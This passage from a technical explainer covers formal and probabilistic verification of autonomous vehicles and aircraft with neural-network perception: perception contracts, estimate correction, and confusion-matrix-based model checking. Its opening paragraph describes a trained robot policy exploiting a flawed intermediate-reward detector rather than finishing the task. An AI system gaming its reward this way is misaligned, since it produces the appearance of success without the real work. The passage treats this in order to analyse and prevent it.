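An extra condition for completing the task can cause false rejections, but it can't make the machine accept an episode that it would otherwise have rejected. Intermediate rewards are riskier because each one depends on a detector that the policy can exploit without finishing the task. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.2 when the robot grasps the handle, and an untrained policy averages 0.05 per episode. Under the reweighting rule, episodes in which the detector wrongly reports a grasp because the gripper is near the handle will become more common,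 since 0.2 is above the average. Alternative conditions add a similar risk. If the task accepts "middle drawer open or lower drawer open", the policy needs to exploit only the weaker detector.

The check that Luo and colleagues used before training can be adapted to these cases. Engineers would run the original policy and compute the reward that the whole machine assigns to each episode. They would then compare the rewards for episodes with false completions or falsely detected intermediate steps with the rewards for the episodes they could replace. Each additional proposition adds another kind of false report to label.

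## Perception contracts for lane keeping and landing

The controller that keeps a car in its lane is often a short formula that an engineer wrote by hand. It acts on mistakes in the camera system, though it doesn't learn to exploit them as the drawer policy did. If the neural network estimates that a drifting car is centered, the controller keeps the car on its current course and the car leaves the lane.

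To prove that a system satisfies "always in lane", engineers normally show that each component meets its own specification. The neural network has no specification, because nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a lane whose center is 1.2 m to the right. The requirement on the whole car is still easy to state, so Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, work backwards from it to the errors that the network can make without endangering the car. Later papers from the same university, Illinois, call the resulting bound a perception contract.

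### Two conditions on one bound

Lane keeping is a loop of four components. The camera s produces an image from the car's state x (its position and heading) and the environment e, such as the lighting and the road surface. The perception module h estimates a few numbers from the image, the controller g turns them into a steering angle, and the car's dynamics f determine the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e))))

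The controller and the dynamics are formulas that a program can analyze. The camera and the network are not, so the proof replaces them with a function M that gives a set of allowed estimates for each true state. M is a perception contract if it meets two conditions:

- **Conformance:** for every relevant state x and every environment e in a stated range, the real estimate h(s(x, e)) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe when the controller receives any estimate in M(x) at each step.

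If both hold, the real system is safe. Its estimate is always one that M allows, so the analysis of M covers its next state.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Any network meets a contract that allows every possible estimate, but nothing can be proved from it. A contract that allows only the exact true value is safe, but no real network meets it.

### Finding the errors a car can tolerate

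The construction starts with a car that has perfect perception. For this car, engineers prove an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, use a simulated electric vehicle in a lane 4 m wide. The perception module estimates the distance d from the lane's center, in meters, and the heading error ψ, in radians. They combine the two into one number:

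V = √(d² + ψ²)

The car starts at most 1.2 m from the center and at most 15 degrees off course, so V is initially at most 1.23. If V never increases, d never exceeds 1.23 m, which is less than the 2 m from the center to the lane boundary.

An estimation error is tolerable if the resulting steering still preserves the invariant. Hsieh and colleagues had already built an algorithm on this idea, using similar invariants. They divide the car's possible positions and headings into a grid and collect at least 300 simulated images for each cell. In each cell, they fit a linear regression to the outputs of LaneNet, a lane-detection network, to get the center of the allowed set, so the center accounts for any consistent bias in those outputs. An optimizer then finds the estimate nearest the center that would make the car break the invariant, and they set the radius of the allowed set just below the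 distance between the two.

The resulting M satisfies the correctness condition by construction, but its conformance has to be measured. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often LaneNet's real outputs fell inside the allowed set. With the finest grid, which had 160 cells, the rate exceeded 90 percent in several cells. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the rates, because LaneNet's outputs varied less there.

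Surprisingly, coverage was worst where the car was safest. When the car is centered and pointing straight ahead, V is 0 and cannot fall, so the smallest perception error breaks the invariant and the allowed radius shrinks to almost nothing. Hsieh and colleagues consider this gap less important because the car is in no danger there. Astorga and colleagues close it by relaxing the invariant to

V after the step ≤ max(V before the step, ρ).

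With ρ = 1, the car can drift as long as V stays at or below 1. V never exceeds 1.23, so the proof that the car stays in its lane still holds.

### Contracts that fit the network's mistakes

A circle around the typical estimate only crudely describes what a car can tolerate, so Astorga and colleagues replace it with a decision tree that compares true and estimated values. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts all the safe estimates in the training data, and a solver searches for an accepted estimate that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the program adds it as a counterexample and proposes another tree.

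One of the published trees covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of center and pointing back toward it. If the true distance is 0.9 m and the heading estimate is correct, the tree rejects an estimate of 0.4 m because the car would steer back too weakly. It accepts an estimate of 1.5 m, which has a slightly larger error but makes the car return more sharply. A contract that limited only the size of the error could not accept the second estimate while rejecting the first.

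Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images as training data, taken from roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn, and divided them into 40 regions by position and heading. Every training estimate was safe in 22 regions under the strict invariant and in 30 under the relaxed one. With the relaxed invariant and speeds from 2.5 to 3 meters per second, the program found a contract in all 40 regions.

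In the other ten regions, some of LaneNet's training outputs break the invariant, mainly when the car is near the edge and facing outward. The contract excludes these outputs, so the conformance condition fails there. The safety theorem therefore does not apply to a car that enters these regions, even though a contract was found.

Astorga and colleagues then recorded 800 simulated 20-second drives and checked whether the contracts separated safe estimates from unsafe ones. The contracts classified 99.9 percent of estimates correctly in the 30 safe regions and 80 to 89 percent in the other ten, depending on the form of the tree. The lower figures are more informative because a contract that accepted every estimate would probably also do well in regions with almost no unsafe ones.

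These contracts can also catch errors that have not yet caused harm. In one test image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. At low speed, the resulting steering preserves the invariant, so a monitor that checked only the car's position would miss the error. At higher speed, steering based on the same estimate violates the invariant. The contract rejects the estimate at either speed because an estimate must be safe in every state that the invariant allows.

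### Landing an aircraft in changing light

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, reverse the construction for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. They fit the size of the allowed set to the network's real errors, then check whether the aircraft can tolerate those errors, and narrow the range of environments if it can't.

A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes along the approach or abandon the landing. The environment has two settings, the intensity of the ambient light (0.2 to 1.2) and the angle of the sun relative to the runway (−0.1 to 0.6 radians). The algorithm, DaRePC, repeats these steps:

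1. Sample states and lighting conditions, run the perception code on them, and fit a center and radius so that slightly more than the desired share of estimates falls inside.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach if it received any allowed estimate at each step.
3. If this set stays inside the boxes, stop and return the contract with its range of environments.
4. If the set lies entirely outside the boxes at some point, return a counterexample.
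5. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove lighting conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and start again.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one. To be 1 − δ confident that true coverage is no more than ε below the measured figure, the method needs

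n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

samples. Li and colleagues wanted 90 percent coverage with ε = 1 percent and δ = 0.1 percent, which requires about 34,500 samples and a measured coverage of 91 percent. They used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the contract covered 92.4 percent of the estimates, and the computed set stayed inside the boxes.

The excluded conditions would have been difficult to guess:

| Ambient light | Sun angle (radians) | Result |
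|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 or above 1.15 | Various | Many conditions excluded |
| 0.95 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 0.4 | Excluded because glare hides the runway points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.4 | Reliable because the sun makes up for the dim light |

The same sun angle is harmless in dim light but dangerous in normal light, so testing each factor separately would miss the problem. Eight of ten simulated landings under excluded conditions left the boxes, so most of the exclusions seem justified.

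All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions succeeded. Success also depended on the starting positions. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 4 m to 40 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

They also applied the method to a drone flying through gates in simulated fog and darkness. Its perception was so sensitive to conditions that they lowered the coverage target to 70 percent. The drone completed all 20 test flights under the accepted conditions but failed 19 of 20 outside them.

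*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from staying within bounds to converging on the desired path. It also tests automated landing with Google Earth images as well as rendered ones.

### Correcting an estimate during a drive

Checking an estimate against a contract requires the true state, which a moving car doesn't know. It can use the contract in reverse, however. For an estimate y, the preimage

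M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

is the set of all true states in which the contract allows that estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use this set to change what the controller receives. They choose the riskiest state in the set, among those that satisfy the invariant, and give the controller the values that perfect perception would report there. If the camera estimates that the car ahead is 30 m away, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 m, the controller acts as if it were 22 m.

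They prove that this preserves the invariant if the true state is always in the preimage and any control action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough for a car 22 m away is also enough for one 30 m away. It is harder to satisfy for steering, because a sharp right turn may be safe near the left edge of the lane and unsafe near the right edge, even if the two positions carry similar risk. Miao and colleagues tuned their risk function by trial and error to meet this condition.

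They also approximated the preimage with a Bayesian neural network, whose output varies each time it is sampled. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, and used a collection of its sampled outputs as the preimage.

The tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car had to follow another car and stay in its lane. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with LaneNet and the object detector YOLOv8n. With correction, those nine stayed safe and 33 of the other 45, or 73 percent, became safe. The corrected runs took on average 2.8 percent longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car was not staying safe merely by stopping.

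Success depended heavily on the controller, as a count of the published results shows:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues found from the logs of the 12 remaining failures that the true state had fallen outside the approximate preimage at some point. On held-out data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. But all three controllers used the same perception and correction, so the controller must also matter. It may take the car into states that the preimage covers poorly, or leave it less room to recover from an error. Miao and colleagues chose severe fog and rain, so the 73 percent is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

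### From a distance to a proposition

A formula such as "always in lane" needs a true or false label, not a distance. A bound on the distance error lets us choose a threshold that never produces a false positive.

Suppose the car is in its lane when its center is at most 1.8 m from the middle of the lane, and the contract limits the error in estimating this distance to 0.3 m. If the detector reports "in lane" only when the estimated distance is at most 1.5 m, the true distance is at most 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 m, so every "in lane" report is correct.

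| Estimated distance | Possible true distance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 1.1 to 1.7 m | The car is in its lane |
| 1.6 m | 1.3 to 1.9 m | Either is possible |
| 2.2 m | 1.9 to 2.5 m | The car is out of its lane |

Lowering the threshold causes some false negatives. A car 1.4 m from the middle is in its lane, but its estimate could be 1.6 m, and the detector would then withhold the label. The label is guaranteed only when the car is within 1.2 m of the middle. For an error bound of b metres, the threshold is 1.8 − b and the label is guaranteed only within 1.8 − 2b. If fog doubled the bound to 0.6 m, the label would be guaranteed only within 0.6 m of the middle.

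The right threshold also depends on the formula. For "always in lane", a monitor should treat an uncertain reading as a violation. If the task is to leave a blocked lane, expressed as "eventually out of lane", an uncertain reading should not count as success, so the detector should report "out of lane" only above 2.1 m. A single threshold would be unsafe for one of the two formulas.

The same rule works for contracts of any shape if the labeling function reports a proposition only when it is true in every state in the preimage M⁻¹(y). Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn sets that could be used this way, though these sets contain the true value only "with high probability".

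If the 0.3 m bound always holds, the chance of a false "in lane" is zero at every step, so false positives cannot accumulate over a long drive as they did in the key example. If the bound holds only 99 percent of the time, errors can accumulate again, although each one causes a false "in lane" only if the car is out of its lane at that moment.

### How far coverage supports the proof

The theorems require every estimate to conform, but measured coverage in the landing and driving studies was between 91 and 99 percent. In the 30 successful landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates fell inside the contract. The rest averaged about 14 per landing, so the theorem's premise probably failed in many landings, though all were safe. One landing left the set of states computed for the proof, which Li and colleagues attribute to the incomplete coverage. Thirty successes in a row are encouraging but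 rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Isolated errors may do little harm because the controller can correct the course at the next good estimate. Hsieh and colleagues similarly argue that an analysis of the whole system can tolerate occasional mistakes because physical motion is smooth. Persistent errors are more dangerous, and an average can hide them. If a contract covered every estimate in 95 percent of lighting conditions and none in the rest, its overall coverage would be 95 percent, but an aircraft landing in the other 5 percent would receive bad estimates all the way to the ground.

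Coverage also depends on which states and environments the researchers sample. The landing contract covered 92.4 percent of estimates from states across the whole region and 98.6 percent of those along actual approaches. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading coverage as a probability that the system is safe, because the test samples may not resemble real driving. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't solve this problem, since it applies only when new cases come from the same distribution as the samples. Strictly, it also requires the contract to be fixed before sampling. Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the same data, but with 40,000 samples the effect is probably small.

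The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Hsieh, Li and colleagues call their model an "approximate abstraction" in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), a later version of the lane-keeping study, and say that the safety proof rests on a strong assumption about coverage. Astorga and colleagues argue that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no mathematical description of every image a camera might produce. They value the contract because it gives testers a precise condition to check, for example on a test track with extra sensors that measure the car's true position. Miao and colleagues say that any method of learning the preimage from data would have the same gap. Another approach is to model detector error probabilistically and calculate the chance of meeting the specification, rather than require full coverage.

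Sayan Mitra, who worked on all of these studies, explains in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that the proof shows the system is safe if the network's errors stay within the bounds, and statistics show how often they do. In the same article, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, which planned to test the method on an experimental aircraft, says that one of the biggest challenges will be determining the uncertainty in the estimates.

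Neither part covers conditions outside the chosen range. The landing contract describes the environment with two numbers, and neither can represent a wet runway or a dirty lens. Li and colleagues say their guarantees make sense only if conditions in use match those in the samples, and they call for ways to detect when they don't. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) likewise concludes that pre-deployment safety measures are often not enough for systems with learned perception, and recommends monitors that run during operation. For the landing system, a monitor would need to check whether the light is within the proven range. "The light is within range" is itself a proposition, and the aircraft needs a reliable detector for it before the rest of the proof applies.

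## Computing the chance that a system with an imperfect detector meets its specification

A perception contract proves a system safe only if every estimate stays within its bound, and the networks in the lane-keeping and landing studies sometimes produced estimates outside the bound. Engineers can instead measure how often the detector makes mistakes and calculate the probability that the whole system still meets its specification. This lets them make claims such as "the car stops in time in at least 95 percent of approaches".

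The calculation uses probabilistic model checking, as in the video search systems, with Storm or PRISM, a similar program. Unlike in video search, a wrong label here changes what the car does next, so the model has to include the controller and the car's movement as well as the detector.

### A pedestrian beside the road

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models a car on a road of 65 cells. The car moves up to ten cells per step, and that number can change by at most one from each step to the next. The car must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk beside cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. At each step, the detector reports a pedestrian, another object or an empty sidewalk, and the controller treats the report as true.

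The detector's error rates come from a confusion matrix, which shows how often it gives each answer for each true class:

| Detector's answer | Pedestrian present | Object present | Sidewalk empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Badithela and colleagues use this matrix to build a Markov chain, a state machine in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. For every position and speed, they look up what the controller would do after each possible answer and give the resulting transition that answer's probability. Storm then calculates the chance that the car satisfies the formula.

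One case is simple enough to check by hand. A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough road to stop, so it has to slow down at each of ten steps. The controller slows down for an object as well as for a pedestrian, but only the answer "pedestrian" brings the car to a complete stop. The first nine answers can therefore be either of the two, and the tenth must be "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

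Badithela and colleagues print this result as 0.895, but the decimal point is in the wrong place.

Mistaking the pedestrian for an empty sidewalk at any step prevents a correct stop, but mistaking the pedestrian for an object does so only at the last step. Suppose that when a pedestrian is present, a second detector outputs "pedestrian" 60 percent of the time and "object" the other 40 percent. It recognizes pedestrians less often than the first detector, which is right 67 percent of the time, but it raises the probability of a correct stop from 0.089 to 1⁹ × 0.6 = 0.6.

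Tuning the detector to report more pedestrians makes the car stop more often for real pedestrians, but also for objects and empty sidewalks, which violates the other half of the specification.

Errors also matter more at some distances than at others. In this example, 80 percent of the test images show a distant pedestrian and 20 percent show a nearby one.

| Detector | Correct when far | Correct when near | Correct overall |
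|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| B | 85% | 99% | 88% |

If the car can still stop after detecting a pedestrian at close range, B is better despite its lower overall accuracy, because A misses nearby pedestrians 20 times as often.

*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore uses a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances and counts propositions instead of objects. If the detector finds four people in a group of five, an ordinary matrix records a missed pedestrian, but "there is a pedestrian at this distance" is still correctly labeled as true, and the car still stops. In tests of a YOLOv3 detector on the NuScenes driving images, the two changes made the safety estimates less conservative. The analysis still assumes that the scene is static and that each object's position is known.

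### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a neural network called TaxiNet to estimate an aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading from camera images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, by moving more than 8 m from the center line, or turn more than 35 degrees away from the center line. The paper divides the distances into five classes and the headings into three. TaxiNet's estimates fell in the correct distance class for 62 percent of 11,108 test images and in the correct heading class for 70 percent.

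| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, and a similar set for distance, replace the camera and the network in the Markov chain. The published model shows how the errors lead to a violation. When the aircraft is on the center line and heading straight, the controller keeps it straight with probability 0.61, turns it right with probability 0.27 and turns it left with probability 0.12. After a right turn, the controller turns it right again with probability 0.037, which takes it past the permitted angle. After a left turn, the probability of a second left turn is only about 0.00004, because TaxiNet recognizes a left heading much more reliably than a right one. The chance of turning too far within two steps is therefore about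 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 percent, nearly all of it from right turns.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Accuracy was higher on the 82 percent of images that passed, at 66 percent for distance and 76 percent for heading, and the calculated probabilities of both violations fell.

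Error rates like these can also guide the design of the controller. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) measure error rates separately for predictions that pass checks, such as a minimum confidence of 0.8, and for those that fail. They then search for controllers that meet a stated requirement. In one of their simulated tests, a robot travels between waypoints and decides at each one whether to continue or wait for another moving agent to pass. The probability that it completes the journey without a collision must be at least 0.9, and the search looks for the best trade-offs between raising that probability and shortening the journey. The resulting controller can act on a prediction that passes the checks and be more cautious after one that fails them. The other test concerns keeping drivers attentive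 in partly automated cars.

All of these calculations depend on rates estimated from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the taxiing results, but only for the model's horizon setting of 4, because the computation exceeded a two-hour limit for longer horizons. Without the intervals, PRISM analyzed a horizon of 30 in less than a tenth of a second.

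### Emergency braking with uncertain error rates

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds the uncertainty into the model. In its example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and must always stay more than 5 m away. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking, based on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. When the detector reports nothing, the car does not brake. The controller has no memory, so a missed detection releases the brake.

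The method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculates a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of the 100 images in a bin. The Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard way to calculate such intervals, gives a 95 percent interval from 82 to 95 percent. With 900 detections in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to between 88 and 92 percent.

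The intervals for all the bins have to be correct at once. If there are 20 bins and the final result needs 95 percent confidence, each interval needs a confidence of

1 − 0.05/20 = 99.75 percent.

This makes the intervals wider, but the chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5 percent.

A confidence interval covers only the average detection rate in a bin, but the rate changes as the car gets closer. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic curve to all the data and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

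The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability can be anywhere within its interval. The model also leaves some transitions open, because a bin does not specify the car's exact distance or speed. PRISM finds the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision that any combination of these possibilities allows. If every interval contains the detector's true rates, the real car is one of the cases in the model, so

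lowest probability ≤ real car's probability of avoiding a collision ≤ highest probability.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this holds with the chosen confidence if the detector's true rate never changes across a bin by more than the fitted curve does. They say this condition largely held in their tests and leave its theoretical study to future work.

### Bin widths and crash tests

They first tested the method with a simulated detector whose true rate at distance d, in meters, was

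p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(d − 35))).

This detector finds the obstacle 82 percent of the time at 20 m, 50 percent at 35 m and 18 percent at 50 m. The car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The table shows how much the method would extend the interval of a bin centered on 35 m if the fitted curve matched the detector exactly.

| Bin width | True rates within the bin | Extension at each end |
|---|---|---|
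| 1 m | 49% to 51% | 2.5 points |
| 5 m | 44% to 56% | 12.4 points |
| 10 m | 38% to 62% | 24.5 points |

Narrow bins need smaller extensions, but each bin contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider. The model also has more states to check. In the tests, the calculated range contained the car's true probability of avoiding a collision at every bin width, although wide bins gave loose bounds. Without the extensions, the range contained the true probability only when the bins were very narrow.

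Some of the looseness comes from adding the full extension at both ends. With unlimited data, the interval for the 10 m bin would run from about 25 to 75 percent, twice the spread of the true rates. In the tests, using only 70 percent of each extension still produced a range that contained the true value, but the theorem does not cover this shortcut.

The second test used the YOLO11 object detector in the driving simulator CARLA. Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 detector outputs during 500 drives toward a parked red Toyota Prius at 6 meters per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 meters per second, and the car crashed 330 times. This puts the true crash probability between 62 and 70 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They compared four ways of modeling the detector:

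| Model of the detector | Simulated detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with extensions | Range contains the true value at every bin width | Range contains the measured interval at every bin width |
| Intervals without extensions | Only for very narrow bins | Only for narrow bins |
| Single measured rates | Similar, with smaller ranges | Never |
| Confidence intervals from the fitted curve | Almost the same results as with the true rates | Fails for narrow bins |

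The fitted curve did well on the simulated detector because that detector follows a logistic curve exactly, which YOLO11 does not. The published ranges appear only in graphs, without exact figures. In CARLA, the method correctly bounded the safety of a system that crashes in two out of three approaches, so a valid bound does not mean the system is safe.

### Five missed frames

Suppose a different car keeps braking after a single detection. Its camera takes five frames before the last point at which it can stop, and its detector misses the obstacle in 10 percent of frames. The chance of missing it in all five depends on how the errors are related:

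| Pattern of errors, each with a 10% miss rate per frame | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.00001 |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss half the time | 0.006 |
| In 1% of approaches the detector never sees the obstacle, and errors in the rest are independent | 0.01 |
| Perfectly correlated errors | 0.1 |

All four detectors have the same confusion matrix, because the matrix counts frames without regard to their order. For this reason, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the difference between short and long gaps in detection as a separate consideration.

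A confidence interval for the miss rate does not account for correlation between errors. With 10 misses in 100 images, the upper end of the interval is 17.6 percent. At that rate, the chance of five independent misses is 0.176⁵, or about 0.00017, which is still almost 600 times lower than the 0.1 chance if errors are perfectly correlated. More data would narrow the interval but would not correct the assumption that misses are independent.

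Correlation can also make a system safer than the calculation suggests. The car that had to slow down for the pedestrian needed a suitable answer from the detector at each of ten successive steps. If the detector gave the same answer every time, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 67 percent, instead of 9 percent. Assuming independence is therefore too optimistic when one correct detection is enough and too pessimistic when the system needs a long series of them. The braking car in CARLA falls in between, because it needs enough detections to keep the brake on but not necessarily all of them.

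The three verification studies make similar assumptions about successive errors, and their models are small:

| Model | Size | Assumption about successive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 65 cells, speeds from 0 to 10, three possible answers | Independent while the true class stays the same |
| Taxiing aircraft | 15 combinations of distance and heading class | Independent once the distance and heading are known |
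| Emergency braking | Distance and speed, one stationary obstacle, yes-or-no detection | Independent once the current state is known |

Calinescu and colleagues likewise add measured error rates to a Markov chain. Storm can handle chains with billions of states, but the supply of labeled images also limits their size, because measuring how each additional feature of the scene affects detection requires labeled images.

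In the braking model, misses can still cluster at long range, where the detection rate is low. But the model does not include a cause of misses that lasts through a whole approach, such as glare or an unusual paint color. If such a cause exists and the state doesn't include it, the theorem no longer applies. The same problem affected the belief updates in the gold mine, where repeated digs gave no new evidence.

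Correlation also affects the confidence intervals, because the Clopper–Pearson method assumes independent images. The 181,000 images came from 500 drives, or about 360 per drive, taken roughly 0.6 m apart. A 5 m bin would contain about 4,300 of them. If each drive's images in that bin all gave the same result, the 4,300 images would provide only as much evidence as 500 independent ones, and the interval should be about three times as wide.

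The crash tests are more reassuring because they used the detector's actual sequence of outputs, including any correlated errors, and the calculated ranges still contained the measured result. This supports the bounds for a red Prius in that simulated setting, but not for obstacles or weather the tests did not include.

Engineers could avoid the independence assumption by counting the complete drives in which the detector misses all five frames, but they would need far more data. If this never happened in 500 independent drives, the true probability could still be as high as 0.006, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 drives with no such case.

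### Conditions that last, and conditions that change

Modeling a lasting cause explicitly can remove much of the correlation. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate Markov chain for each environmental condition, with TaxiNet confusion matrices for bright and dark images. For one combination of distance and heading, TaxiNet was correct 964 times in bright images and gave a particular wrong heading 44 times. In dark images, it was correct 499 times and gave that wrong heading 621 times. An average over both sets would hide the worse condition, as it would for a perception contract's coverage.

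The same method would give the correct probability, 0.01, for the third row of the five-frame table by combining two chains. One chain would cover the 1 percent of approaches in which the detector misses the obstacle every time, and the other would cover the rest. Errors could be modeled as independent within each chain. This works only for causes that someone has identified and collected images for.

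In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) study the related problem of whether a model built in one environment still applies in another. They also use an interval Markov decision process, but then collect new data and calculate the probability that the detector's rates in the new environment fall within the model's intervals.

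For a single bin, suppose the model covers detection rates from 82 to 95 percent, and every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before seeing new data. If the detector then finds the obstacle in 44 of 50 new images, the probability that its true rate is in the model's range is about 80 percent. If it finds the obstacle in only 35, the probability falls to about 1 percent, and the original safety result provides almost no evidence about safety in the new environment.

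The final guarantee is the product of two probabilities. If there is a 90 percent probability that the model covers the new environment, and every system the model covers is safe at least 95 percent of the time, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. Wider intervals raise the first probability but usually lower the second.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that follows waypoints and on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must build momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A neural network estimated the car's position from images, while the controller received its true speed. The check reliably distinguished the original conditions from changed ones. However, the model draws new environmental conditions at every time step, so it too leaves out glare that lasts for a whole run.
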